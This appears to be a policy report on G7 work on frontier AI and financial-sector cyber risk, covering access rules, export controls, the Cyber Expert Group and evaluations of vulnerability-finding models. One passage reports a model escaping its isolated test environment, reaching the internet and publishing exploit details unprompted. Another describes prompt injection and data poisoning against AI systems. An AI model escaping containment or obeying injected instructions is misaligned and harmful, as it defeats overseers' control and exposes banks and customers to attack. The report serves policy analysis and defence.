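# G7 Coordination on Frontier AI in Finance and the Economic-Security Case for Restricting Some AI Services

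## The G7, financial stability and the ways an AI model can be supplied

A bank in Paris wants to find flaws in its own software before criminals do. Some of the strongest tools for that job in 2026 are American AI models, so the bank needs an American company to sell it access and the American government to allow the sale. If the government refuses, the bank cannot use those models, and neither can the banks in Tokyo and London with which it exchanges payments every day.

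The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large advanced economies, spent much of 2026 on AI that finds software flaws quickly. Its finance ministers and central banks had to work out how to prepare for this AI, and its leaders had to discuss who may use it. At the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, in June, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told leaders and technology executives that "our financial systems are interconnected" and that both sides gain if Europeans can safely use the best models, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

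Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. They can be used to find vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software that an attacker can use. For example, a program that receives payment messages might fail to check how long a message is. An overlong message then spills into memory that the program needs for something else, and a skilled attacker can use the spill to take over the machine. A patch repairs the flaw, in this case perhaps with a few lines of code that reject any message over a set length. Once someone finds the vulnerability, a supplier often writes the patch, but the bank has to test and install it before the hole is closed. Attackers and defenders search for vulnerabilities in much the same way, so one model can serve both.

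### What the G7 is

The G7 countries are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union participates fully as a "nonenumerated" member, meaning it isn't counted as an eighth. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?*, the seven countries produced about 45 percent of the world's output in 2025.

The G7 has no charter or headquarters staff, and the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025) states that it has no legal existence or official members. The country that holds the presidency each year hosts the meetings, sets the agenda, supplies the staff and decides which outsiders to invite. France holds the presidency in 2026 and the United States in 2027.

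G7 members agree their texts by consensus. *G7/8 Documents by Type, 1975–2024* (Warren and Koch, 2025) counts a document as a communiqué only if all the leaders negotiated it and agreed to it, so a single government can keep a sentence out. The host writes a chair's summary and may include views that other participants did not share. For two years running, the leaders have not managed a joint communiqué for the whole summit and have issued separate statements on single subjects instead. Their passage on frontier AI and finance is therefore in a statement about economic growth.

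None of these texts is legally binding, but the German Health Ministry's *The Group of Seven* says they still carry weight because other countries and international organisations look to what the seven decide. In practice, a G7 commitment takes effect when each member's ministries and supervisors act on it under their existing powers. A G7 text cannot oblige the United States to let a French bank use an American model, or France to make its banks install patches faster.

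### The finance, digital and leaders' tracks

The G7 splits its work into ministerial tracks. The French presidency has seven (foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, the digital sector, the environment and home affairs), with almost 60 working groups below them. The leaders' summit process sits above the tracks. AI in finance falls mainly to the finance track, the digital track and the leaders.

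The finance track consists of the finance ministers, the central bank governors and their deputies. The French Treasury's *France's G7 Presidency in 2026* describes it as the historical heart of the G7, which began in the 1970s as a response to the oil crisis and disorder in the currency markets. The deputies do the technical work between ministerial meetings. In 2026 the ministers held several of their meetings alongside larger gatherings in Washington and Bangkok. Their main meeting was in Paris on 18 May, and the heads of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Financial Stability Board attended.

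These officials are responsible for financial stability, meaning that the financial system can keep making payments, lending and settling trades when something goes wrong. Software failures can threaten it because banks owe one another money and buy from the same suppliers, so a failure at one firm can stop others from operating. The Banque de France, France's central bank, says cyber security has been a G7 priority since 2015. It lists growing dependence on a highly concentrated technological infrastructure and a greater chance that errors will spread among the risks of AI in finance. Finance ministries and central banks can do a good deal about such risks, since in most countries they either supervise the banks or work closely with those who do. They generally don't decide which foreigners may use an American AI model. In the United States, the Commerce Department issued the June directive,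 the order of 12 June 2026 barring foreign nationals from two of the AI company Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

The ministers for digital affairs and technology run the G7's digital track, which has a wider scope. At their meeting in Paris on 29 May 2026, they covered secure AI, small firms' use of AI, the energy that computing consumes and children's safety online. Their *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026) acknowledges that malicious actors may misuse AI, including in cyber attacks. It also discusses the benefits of open AI at length, and the ministers published a separate vocabulary for describing open AI. The declaration refers to a G7 Cyber Working Group, which is separate from the Cyber Expert Group that advises the finance ministers.

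The leaders meet once a year, and in 2026 they met at Évian from 15 to 17 June. Their personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate the texts beforehand. Leaders can take up matters that cut across ministries, such as those involving both trade and security, and they assign tasks. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to continue discussing the opportunities and risks of AI with supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies. Citing the latest advances in frontier models, they also asked the Cyber Expert Group to get its members to share more information and to identify the practices that work best. The finance ministers and governors had used almost the same words a month earlier, in the G7's *Finance Ministers' and Central Bank Governors' Communiqué*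 (2026), to describe work the group was already doing, so tasks can start with officials as well as with leaders.

### The CEG, the FSB, the IMF and the G20

The Cyber Expert Group (CEG) advises the finance track on cyber security. Its members come from the central banks, finance ministries and supervisory authorities of the G7 countries; Germany, for instance, sends representatives from all three. The Bank of England and the US Treasury chair it jointly, according to the Bundesbank's *G7 Cyber Expert Group*, and it usually meets five times a year. Its mandate is permanent, so it does not depend on the interest of each new presidency. The group publishes recommendations, for example on the cyber risks that banks take on from outside suppliers, and runs exercises to rehearse the authorities' response to an attack.

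The Financial Stability Board (FSB), in Basel, coordinates financial authorities on risks to the global financial system. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries and from Hong Kong, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland, along with international bodies such as the European Central Bank. It looks for weak points in the system, agrees policies and checks whether members carry them out. By its own description, the FSB is not based on a treaty and its policies are not legally binding, but the members that agree them have the authority to apply them at home.

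The International Monetary Fund (IMF), by contrast, is a formal institution dating from 1944, with 191 member countries. It monitors their economies, advises them, lends to countries in difficulty and trains officials. The IMF puts its lending capacity at about $1 trillion. It has contact with the finance ministries of many poorer countries outside the G7 and the FSB.

The Group of Twenty (G20) is a wider forum than the G7, made up of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its members include China, India, Brazil and Russia. Like the G7, it has no staff of its own and decides by consensus, and its agreements are not legally binding, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G20 Do?* The FSB reports regularly to the G20, but the G20 does not run it. The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and will host the leaders in Miami on 14 and 15 December.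 It has not invited the head of the IMF, according to Reuters' *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026).

### Open weights, hosted services and gated access

The way the maker supplies the model determines what the Paris bank receives and what anyone can later take from the bank.

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. The maker of an open-weight model publishes that file, so anyone with enough computing power can download it, run it on their own machines and train it further. A bank that runs the model this way never has to send its code outside the bank, and no outsider can switch the model off.

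The G7 digital ministers' *Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language* (2026) sorts published models into four tiers. "Open Source AI with Open Data" includes the weights, the code and all the training data. "Open Source AI" may leave out data that the maker cannot legally or technically share, provided the maker describes what is missing. "Open Weights AI" includes the weights and the code needed to run them, under a licence that lets people use, inspect, change and pass on the model without restriction. "Weights Available AI" includes the same files, but the licence may impose restrictions, such as on commercial use or use in certain countries. The typology is non-binding, and the ministers present it as a first attempt. The weights are public in all four tiers, so the tiers differ little in what can be undone later. This report calls all of them open-weight models.

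Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. The developer can take down its own download page, but copies will remain on other people's machines and work as well as the original. If the developer discovers that the model helps criminals as readily as legitimate users, it can publish a more cautious version, but users can keep the old one. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing certain requests. A restrictive licence gives the developer grounds to sue, but only people it can identify. A government can punish companies within its reach for hosting or using the weights, which may well deter a bank but will do much less to deter a criminal group abroad.

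With a hosted service, the weights stay on computers that the maker owns or rents. The customer sends a question, or a piece of software to examine, over the internet and gets an answer back. The maker can limit what the model will help with, watch for misuse, close an account, replace the model for everybody at once or withdraw it. The government of the maker's country can also use this control by giving orders to the company. Technically, a hosted service can be cut off within hours. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and on Saturday 13 June, the day after the June directive, it announced that it was closing access to both, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026).

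A provider cannot take back what its model has already sent. A customer who received a list of vulnerabilities keeps it even if the provider later cuts off access. A competitor who has collected enough answers can use them to train its own model, a practice called distillation.

Gated access is a hosted service that the maker offers only to users whom it, or a government, has approved. The maker can shut it off, as with any hosted service, but whoever approves users can also remove one without affecting the rest. Of Anthropic's two June models, Fable 5 was open to the general public, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to find software vulnerabilities, while Mythos 5 was mainly for approved organisations. The "trusted partners" idea that G7 leaders discussed at Évian would have been a form of gated access for users outside the United States, going by the description in iTnews'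 *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

Gated access does little to help a bank that worries about being cut off. The model's maker or the maker's government can withdraw the bank's approval, and the bank's own government cannot restore the service.

### Economic security and export control

Economic security means protecting a country's economy against coercion, dependence on rivals and the loss of strategic technology. The G7 leaders used the phrase in June 2026 without defining it, but the passage around it gives a fair idea of what they had in mind. They wrote of reliable supply chains, of "reducing excessive dependencies" in strategic sectors and critical technologies, and of the risk that technology leaks out. (They also wrote of identifying "vulnerabilities", by which they meant weak points in an industry or a supply chain. In this report the word always means a flaw in software.)

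Until recently most of this concerned physical goods. The economic security chapter of the finance ministers' May communiqué deals with critical minerals and customs checks on small parcels from online shops. AI appears later, under new technologies in the financial sector. But the definition easily fits an AI model too. An American official who wants to keep a model at home can cite the risk of technology leaking, and a French official whose banks have just lost access to it can cite dependence.

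An export control is a legal limit on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The most familiar kind requires a company to get a licence before shipping certain chips or machine tools abroad. Knowledge and computer files are harder to stop at a border, so American law also regulates who receives them. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". An American firm may therefore need a licence to show certain material to a Japanese engineer in the New York office of a Tokyo bank, but not to show it to the engineer's American colleague. Foreigners with permanent residence in the United States are generally treated as Americans under this rule.

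The June directive also based its restriction on nationality. Machine-tool sellers can apply that test because they have few buyers and know who they are. A company that sells a model over the internet may have millions of users and usually does not know their nationality.

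## 2016 to 2025: how the G7 came to treat AI as a risk in finance

The G7's financial authorities had worked on cyber security for years before they turned to AI, and they applied the same methods to it. Those methods were to agree on a short set of non-binding principles, plan how to help one another during an attack, and then rehearse.

### The Fundamental Elements

The CEG dates from Germany's G7 presidency in 2015. In October 2016 the G7 (2016) published the first of what became its "Fundamental Elements" series, eight principles for cyber security in the financial sector. They cover strategy, governance, risk assessment, monitoring, response, recovery, information sharing and continuous learning. The *G7 Chair's Press Release* (Ministry of Finance of Japan and Bank of Japan, 2016) described the elements as non-binding best practices that firms and public bodies of any size could adapt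 to the risks they face.

Under the governance element, a bank's board should set the bank's tolerance for cyber risk, meaning how much disruption it is prepared to accept, and then oversee the security programme. The G7 did not suggest a figure for this tolerance. The board of the Paris bank might decide that payments can stop for two hours but not for two days, and its engineers would then need backup systems good enough to meet that limit.

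The element on risk assessment also applies to public authorities, which should map the critical functions of their financial system, such as deposits, payments and the settlement of trades, and look for single points of failure. For example, a supervisor might find that nearly all the large banks in its country buy their payment software from one company, so that one vulnerability in that software could stop most of the country's payments. The G7 left it to national authorities to decide what to do about such weaknesses.

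Later sets took the same form. The next year, the G7 (2017) published elements for assessing a firm's security. It called them "legally non-binding" but also presented them as a clear G7 view of effective practice. Supervisors could therefore cite them without having to change their own rules.

The G7's *Next Steps for Strengthening International Financial Sector Cyber Resilience* (2018) introduced two more sets of elements. One covers threat-led penetration testing, in which testers attack a firm with its permission, using what is known about real attackers. The other covers managing cyber risks from outside suppliers, including through contingency planning and monitoring for risks to the whole system. An AI company that sells a hosted service to a bank is an outside supplier, so a bank that followed the 2018 advice would have had some plan for an outage at its AI provider. In 2022 the G7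 added elements on ransomware, malicious software that locks a firm's files until the firm pays. These were also advisory, according to the Bundesbank's *G7 countries adopt reports on cybersecurity* (2022).

It is hard to measure whether the G7's work changed what banks did. A bank that improves its backups may be following the G7's principles or responding to its own supervisor's threat of a fine. G7 ministers raised a version of this question in the *Chair's Summary* (2019) of their meeting at Chantilly, France, which asked the CEG to review whether the elements had "sufficiently influenced the drive towards consistency" in what authorities recommend to financial firms.

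### Exercises and joint protocols

Besides written principles, the authorities needed practice in contacting each other across borders during an incident, so the CEG ran its first joint exercise in June 2019. Reuters, as quoted by the National Law Review, reported beforehand that 24 authorities would take part over three days. The scenario was malicious software in a technical component that much of the financial sector uses, an example of the single point of failure in the 2016 elements. At Chantilly the ministers called the exercise the first of its kind among financial authorities and agreed to plan more.

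*G-7 Fundamental Elements of Cyber Exercise Programmes* (2020) then set out how to run such exercises. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents an invented emergency and asks participants what each of them would do, without using any real systems. In a functional exercise, staff carry out their actual duties in a simulated setting. Planners who spot a gap in the response plan while writing the scenario may leave it in place to see whether participants find it. Afterwards, each weakness should have a fix, a person responsible for the fix and a target date.

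Ministers also took part. Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary, joined her counterparts in a cyber exercise in November 2021 and endorsed renewing the CEG's mandate, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen's Virtual Meeting* (2021).

The April 2024 exercise used a more ambitious scenario. According to the Banque de France's *G7 Cyber Expert Group conducts cross-border coordination exercise in the financial sector* (2024), it assumed a large attack on financial firms and market infrastructure in all the G7 countries, and 23 authorities took part along with private companies. It mainly aimed to improve how the authorities communicate and coordinate, so ministers would have learned little about how fast banks can repair their software, even from a very good performance. The group completed another cross-border exercise on 18 May 2026,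 which the Banque de France announced that July in *Le groupe d'experts cybersécurité du G7 conduit avec succès son exercice* (2026).

The G7 Cyber Expert Group also worked on recovery from attacks. When attackers break into a bank, other firms may cut their connections to it, and somebody then has to decide when it is safe to reconnect. The group's *Framework for Reconnection Best Practice* (2025) helps countries and institutions write their own procedures for this and, like the group's other documents, isn't prescriptive.

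### The Hiroshima process

The G7's leaders had started separate work on advanced AI at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. That October they announced eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. According to the National Law Review, the principles call on developers of the most advanced systems to, among other things, identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, both before and after they put a system on the market. Officials then took more than a year to finish a framework for voluntary reporting. The Italian G7 Presidency's *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework* (2024) described the framework's purpose as making developers more transparent and their safety measures easier to compare.

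### Stresa and Banff

The G7's finance track began to work seriously on AI under Italy's presidency in 2024. At Stresa that May, the finance ministers and central bank governors promised to share their experiences "to forge a common G7 view" on how to benefit from AI while limiting its harms. The harms they named were largely economic, including effects on the labour market and, for financial stability, herd behaviour. If many investment funds rely on similar AI models, the models may all recommend selling the same bonds at the same time, and the price then falls much further than the news would justify.

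In a different chapter of the same communiqué, the ministers named AI and quantum computing as sources of new cyber challenges "that are not yet fully understood". The finance track therefore had two separate concerns about AI in 2024: what financial firms might do with it and what attackers might do with it.

To work towards the common view, the G7 (2024) finance ministers and governors set up a panel of outside experts. They asked it about growth, government use of AI, financial stability, skills and the environment. The list of core areas they published that October did not include cyber security. The panel's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Financial and Economic Policy Making* (G7 High-Level Panel of Experts, 2025), warns that opinions about the best approach will inevitably diverge, and acknowledges that the panel's own members differed. Seven governments with national interests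 to defend may find it even harder to agree.

Canada held the presidency in 2025, and the ministers met at Banff from 20 to 22 May. The G7 communiqué has one short paragraph on AI, mostly about productivity. On finance, the ministers recognised AI's benefits and the need to "monitor and assess potential risks to financial stability as AI adoption ...".

The last five words tie the risk to adoption, implying that it grows as banks, insurers and funds use more AI and that authorities should track it by monitoring those firms. But a bank that uses no AI can still be harmed if criminals use AI to find vulnerabilities in its software, a risk that counting AI projects in banks would miss.

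The ministers had also softened their language. At Stresa they spoke of "closely monitoring and mitigating" the adverse effects, but at Banff they dropped the references to mitigation and herd behaviour. I wouldn't read much into that on its own, since seven governments have to accept every sentence and short texts leave things out.

The ministers again gave cyber security its own paragraph. They said they would keep strengthening their shared protocols for a significant incident and looked forward to the CEG's assessment of what AI means for cyber security.

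### The CEG's statement on AI, September 2025

That assessment was a five-page statement by the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), the fullest account of how G7 financial authorities saw AI and hacking before 2026. The group wrote that the statement "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations" and was meant to raise awareness. It described AI as "the latest in a continuum of significant innovations" and noted that the financial sector had long used some form of AI.

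Much of the statement consists of examples, starting with ways AI can help defenders. AI can detect odd activity on a bank's network and respond while the attack is still going on. It can recognise new patterns of payment fraud and the deepfakes (fabricated images, video or voices) that criminals use to get through identity checks. It can also summarise incidents for security staff and help a bank watch its suppliers for signs of trouble. The group gave a single line to AI's ability to detect software vulnerabilities, help decide which ones to patch first, and predict system failures.

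The group listed three ways attackers could use AI. AI can write phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, and tailor each one to its recipient. It may be able to produce malicious software that keeps changing to avoid detection, so that less skilled criminals could attempt attacks that used to be beyond them. The third use is reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, which the group described as helping attackers search networks and software libraries faster when scouting a target. The heading for this use, "Automated Exploit Development", suggests something more serious, in which AI writes working exploits, the programs or techniques that take advantage of vulnerabilities.

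AI systems can also be the target. The group gave three examples here:

- Data poisoning. An attacker tampers with the data that a model learns from or works with, which can make it less accurate or leave a hidden weakness to exploit later.
- Data leaks. An employee who pastes confidential code into a public chatbot may have disclosed it.
- Prompt injection. An attacker manipulates the instructions that a model receives. For example, a customer's email might contain text telling the bank's AI assistant to send back other customers' details.

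The group then considered the implications for supervision. Malicious use of AI could cause more outages, data breaches and fraud. Weak human oversight could delay the discovery of an incident, and poorly trained models may behave unpredictably. Firms without AI expertise may be especially exposed. Many of these risks would apply to any complicated new technology a bank buys.

The group's point about concentration is more specific to AI. If many banks rely on one AI provider, a serious cyber incident at that provider could affect all of them at once. How bad this would be depends on what the banks use the service for and how easily they could replace it. The group was thinking of an attack on the provider, but the same reasoning applies to any interruption. A bank would also need a substitute if a government ordered the provider to cut off its access to the model.

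The group offered financial institutions seven questions. Does the firm's governance respond to new AI risks? Are its AI systems secure by design? Does it check where its data comes from? Does it record and review anomalies? Can its systems withstand impersonation and AI-enabled fraud? Has it updated its incident plans for attacks that use or target AI? How will it find people who can evaluate and monitor the technology?

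A bank could answer all of these sensible questions well and still take two months to install an urgent patch. The group did not ask about that delay, which matters a great deal if AI makes vulnerabilities much quicker to find, because attackers can use a flaw until it is patched.

Authorities got four suggestions. They could build up their own understanding of the risks, encourage the leaders of financial firms to take an interest, talk to technology companies and academics, and integrate AI into their existing risk management processes. The fourth follows from the idea that AI is on a continuum with earlier innovations. If it is, the existing rules on outages, suppliers and testing should cover it, and supervisors only need to update them.

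There is a decent case for that view. Banks already had to keep their systems running whatever the cause of a failure, and a stolen password does the same damage whether a person or a model wrote the phishing email. Separate AI rules would also have become outdated quickly. The group also hedged its claims, told countries to keep monitoring developments, and said that AI could increase the frequency and impact of attacks.

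The view's weakness is that it assumes each innovation arrives gradually. Guidance that takes years to agree and exercises that may be two years apart work well enough at that pace, but badly if the technology changes sharply between reviews. The 2016 elements tell firms to review their plans "when events warrant", but somebody has to notice the event, and the statement includes no measure of AI capability that an authority could use to decide when to act.

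The group's statement for banks exposed to the strongest AI models ends with eleven outside references for firms to consult, from American, British, French, EU and other bodies. The list does not include the Hiroshima code, the G7's own code for the companies building those models.

### Two texts from December 2025

In December 2025 the G7 Cyber Expert Group (CEG) released another set of principles, *G7 Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response and Recovery*, dated September 2025, the same month as the statement on AI. The principles cover what the group calls an arrangement, meaning an agreement made in advance among authorities, financial firms and important suppliers about how they will act together in a serious incident.

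The ten elements cover how to set up, use, maintain and test such an arrangement. Members should agree what kinds of incident will activate it and who leads, keep contact lists current, and have another way to communicate if the telephone network or the power fails. They might also agree not to speak publicly about another member without its consent. The group also discussed how large an arrangement should be, since a larger one is less likely to leave out someone important but a smaller one can decide faster and keep secrets better.

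The group's co-chairs said the principles would be a useful tool for organisations reviewing their own plans, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Publishes Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response*. The principles do not contain the word "AI". The closest reference is in the element on threat intelligence, which gives the effects of "emerging technologies" as an example of what members might discuss. The scenario is still one severe incident that everyone can respond to together, and the principles include no guidance on handling many vulnerabilities at the same time, each in different software.

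A few days later, on 9 December, the ministers for industry, digital affairs and technology met in Montréal. In their declaration (G7, 2025), they treated AI mainly as a source of growth. They promoted a blueprint to help small and medium-sized firms adopt it and a toolkit for deploying it responsibly. They recognised the Hiroshima reporting framework and encouraged the OECD to help people understand the companies' reports. In their one sentence on open models, they acknowledged that open-source solutions can support growth by spreading scientific and technical knowledge, but they did not weigh this against misuse.

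### Who may use the strongest models

None of these texts deals with who may use the strongest models. The Montréal ministers discussed what holds firms back from adopting AI and named shortages of talent and skills. They seem to have assumed that a firm with enough money and trained staff could buy any model it wanted. The CEG made much the same assumption when it advised banks to explore AI for their defences.

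The G7 already had a vocabulary for discussing access and dependence. At Stresa in 2024 the finance ministers wrote about economic security and "safeguarding critical and emerging technologies", but in a passage on supply chains and unfair trade practices, many paragraphs before they reached AI. At Banff the chapter on economic security was about subsidies, overcapacity and small parcels. In Montréal the ministers discussed excessive dependence on foreign suppliers at some length, and their examples were semiconductors, medical supplies and internet-connected devices.

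In each case, the G7 was worried about depending on countries outside the group. It had not agreed on any text about what should happen if one member decided to stop supplying AI to another that depended on it.

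## From April 2026: how AI that finds software flaws threatens banks, and the evidence

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it had decided not to put on general sale. Anthropic's staff had found that this general-purpose model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had used it over a few weeks to find thousands of vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

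Anthropic gave three examples, all of which developers had already patched. The first was a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The second was a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. In the third, Mythos Preview combined several vulnerabilities in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. The model did nearly all of its searching without human steering.

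Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work. Its skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, according to an IMF note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*. A government that restricted only models built for hacking would therefore have missed this one. Any company that trains a model to program better may also make it better at attacking software.

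Anthropic wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous answers before it offered such a model widely, and it planned to try them first on a less capable model. Meanwhile, it gave a selected group access through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

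This gated access was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic expected other models to have the same abilities soon, some of them in less careful hands, so the partners had to repair as much as they could in the meantime. In October it announced that it would move the partners into a broader programme with three levels of access for qualified security professionals.

### What the controlled tests found

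Spain's central bank, the Banco de España (2026), cautioned in its spring financial stability report that all the information available at the time came from Anthropic. It added that the announcement might partly be commercial positioning in a very competitive market.

The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, published its own results within a week, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some of its tests are standalone puzzles in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level puzzles, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

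Attacking a real company takes many such steps in the right order, so the institute also built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack has 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control equipment.

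These networks were easier targets than a bank. Nobody was watching them, they had no defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own once inside. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Large banks spend heavily on security, so the result may apply more to the smaller firms that supply them.

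Scores rose in May, when a later version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. On the expert puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Anthropic's decision to hold back its model kept these abilities scarce for only a few weeks, although OpenAI also restricted the specialised cyber version of GPT-5.5.

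The institute also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow from one hour to four in a little over nine months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the trend, but it is hard to tell by how much, because the institute had only six tasks of eight hours or more and the two models solved nearly all of them.

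In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech on 30 June at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, estimated that open-weight models are perhaps four to eight months behind frontier models. On that estimate, open-weight models with the abilities of April's Mythos Preview would appear between August and December 2026, and nobody could recall them once they were released.

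Adrian and colleagues report that in one of Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview escaped from the isolated environment where staff had placed it, reached the internet, emailed a researcher and, without instruction, published details of an exploit on public websites. A bank that uses such a model to look for vulnerabilities in its own software would have to guard against the model itself as well as criminals.

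### From a vulnerability to a financial crisis

Criminals regularly steal data and money from banks, and even a serious break-in need not endanger the financial system. A crisis requires several failures in sequence, and at each point somebody has a chance to stop it. Suppose that 40 banks in the G7 countries use the same software to read incoming payment messages.

If a defender uses an AI model to find a dozen vulnerabilities in that software in an afternoon, the developer gets a private report and the trouble may end there. Developers can also run the same models on new code before release, so that fewer vulnerabilities reach the banks. Some financial software has also been protected by being closed and industry-specific, which the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) describes as harder to target than open-source software. That protection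 is probably weakening. Adrian and colleagues write that advanced models can find vulnerabilities in old or specialised code, including code in programming languages that few human attackers know.

If a criminal finds the vulnerabilities, or learns of them later, the attack may come before the banks have installed the patches. Breeden pointed out that publishing a patch can itself help attackers, who can study it to work out what it repairs. Banks could install patches faster, but a bank that skips testing to do so risks installing a faulty one. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused outages at its customers.

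Banks can also prioritise the most urgent patches. The security company Qualys counted 48,172 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, or more than 130 a day, IT Brief New Zealand reported. Only 357, about one a day, were both remotely exploitable and in active use by attackers. However, a bank often learns which ones are urgent because someone has already been attacked. The remaining option is to switch the vulnerable system off. In October 2026, while central banks were monitoring a global cyber threat, security agencies urged organisations to update immediately or take systems offline, according to *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* (Morina, 2026). Switching a system off interrupts service for customers, as an attack would, but lets the bank choose when.

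Once attackers are inside a bank's network, the damage depends on how far they can move. Adrian and colleagues recommend dividing networks into sections and limiting what each user and program can reach, so that attackers who break in through the payment software cannot get to customer accounts. They cite CrowdStrike's estimate that attackers in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine to others. A security team that needs an hour to assemble will be too late, so the barriers have to be in place beforehand.

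When 40 banks run the same software, the same attack can work on many of them within days, and they all need help from the same supplier at once. A large cloud company that rents computing to many banks is also a single point of failure, much like the shared AI provider that the CEG warned about in 2025. Banks could reduce the danger by using different suppliers or keeping a tested substitute ready. But a bank that adds a second supplier pays the whole cost while much of the benefit goes to other banks, so authorities probably have to push banks to do this. The G7 advised authorities in 2016 to look for such weak points, but Adrian and colleagues still describe the monitoring of dependence on suppliers as at an early stage, with few standard measures.

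When a payment or deposit service stops, a bank that expects €500 million from others in the morning may be unable to make its own payments in the afternoon. Ordinary technical faults have already spilled over into core markets, including a February 2025 outage at TARGET, the euro area's central payment and settlement services, and a 2023 fault in the Bank of England's payment system. To speed recovery, Breeden asked whether key firms should have to keep completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their core systems on empty machines. She also asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, and cited Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, a shared network of bank branches that keeps working during blackouts.

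If the service stays down, people begin to doubt the banks. Customers who cannot reach their accounts at one bank may empty their accounts at another. Other banks may refuse to lend to one whose records they no longer trust, and a bank short of cash may have to sell assets quickly at low prices, which also hurts other holders of those assets. The IMF listed lost confidence, cash shortages and forced sales among the possible results of an attack on several institutions at once. Deposit insurance, the usual remedy for panic, pays customers when their bank has failed, but it does much less for them when their bank has enough money and its computers are down. Emergency lending by a central bank can cover the cash shortage, provided the central bank and the borrower can still make the transfer.

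AI makes the early part of this sequence more likely because it speeds up finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. Whether the later part follows depends mostly on precautions that banks would also need for a power cut or a bad software update.

### AI agents in markets and payments

Breeden called cyber attacks her most immediate concern for financial stability, but her speech dealt with two other concerns. Both involve AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a series of actions with little supervision.

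Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk jobs such as research. Letting agents trade could cause the herd behaviour that worried G7 ministers at Stresa. The Bank of England is running simulations to learn which features of an agent's design encourage this behaviour. It is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Breeden suggested that markets might need automatic limits or "kill switches" for faulty AI models, like the circuit breakers that halt trading after a sharp fall.

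In payments, agents so far mainly recommend purchases, and a person still pays. Technology companies are working to automate that last step. The problems are mostly legal and practical, such as how a customer gives an agent permission for many purchases at once and who bears the loss when it buys the wrong thing.

### What Glasswing members found

Glasswing members used Mythos Preview on software that people rely on, whereas the tests above measured what models can do under artificial conditions. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations to the project.

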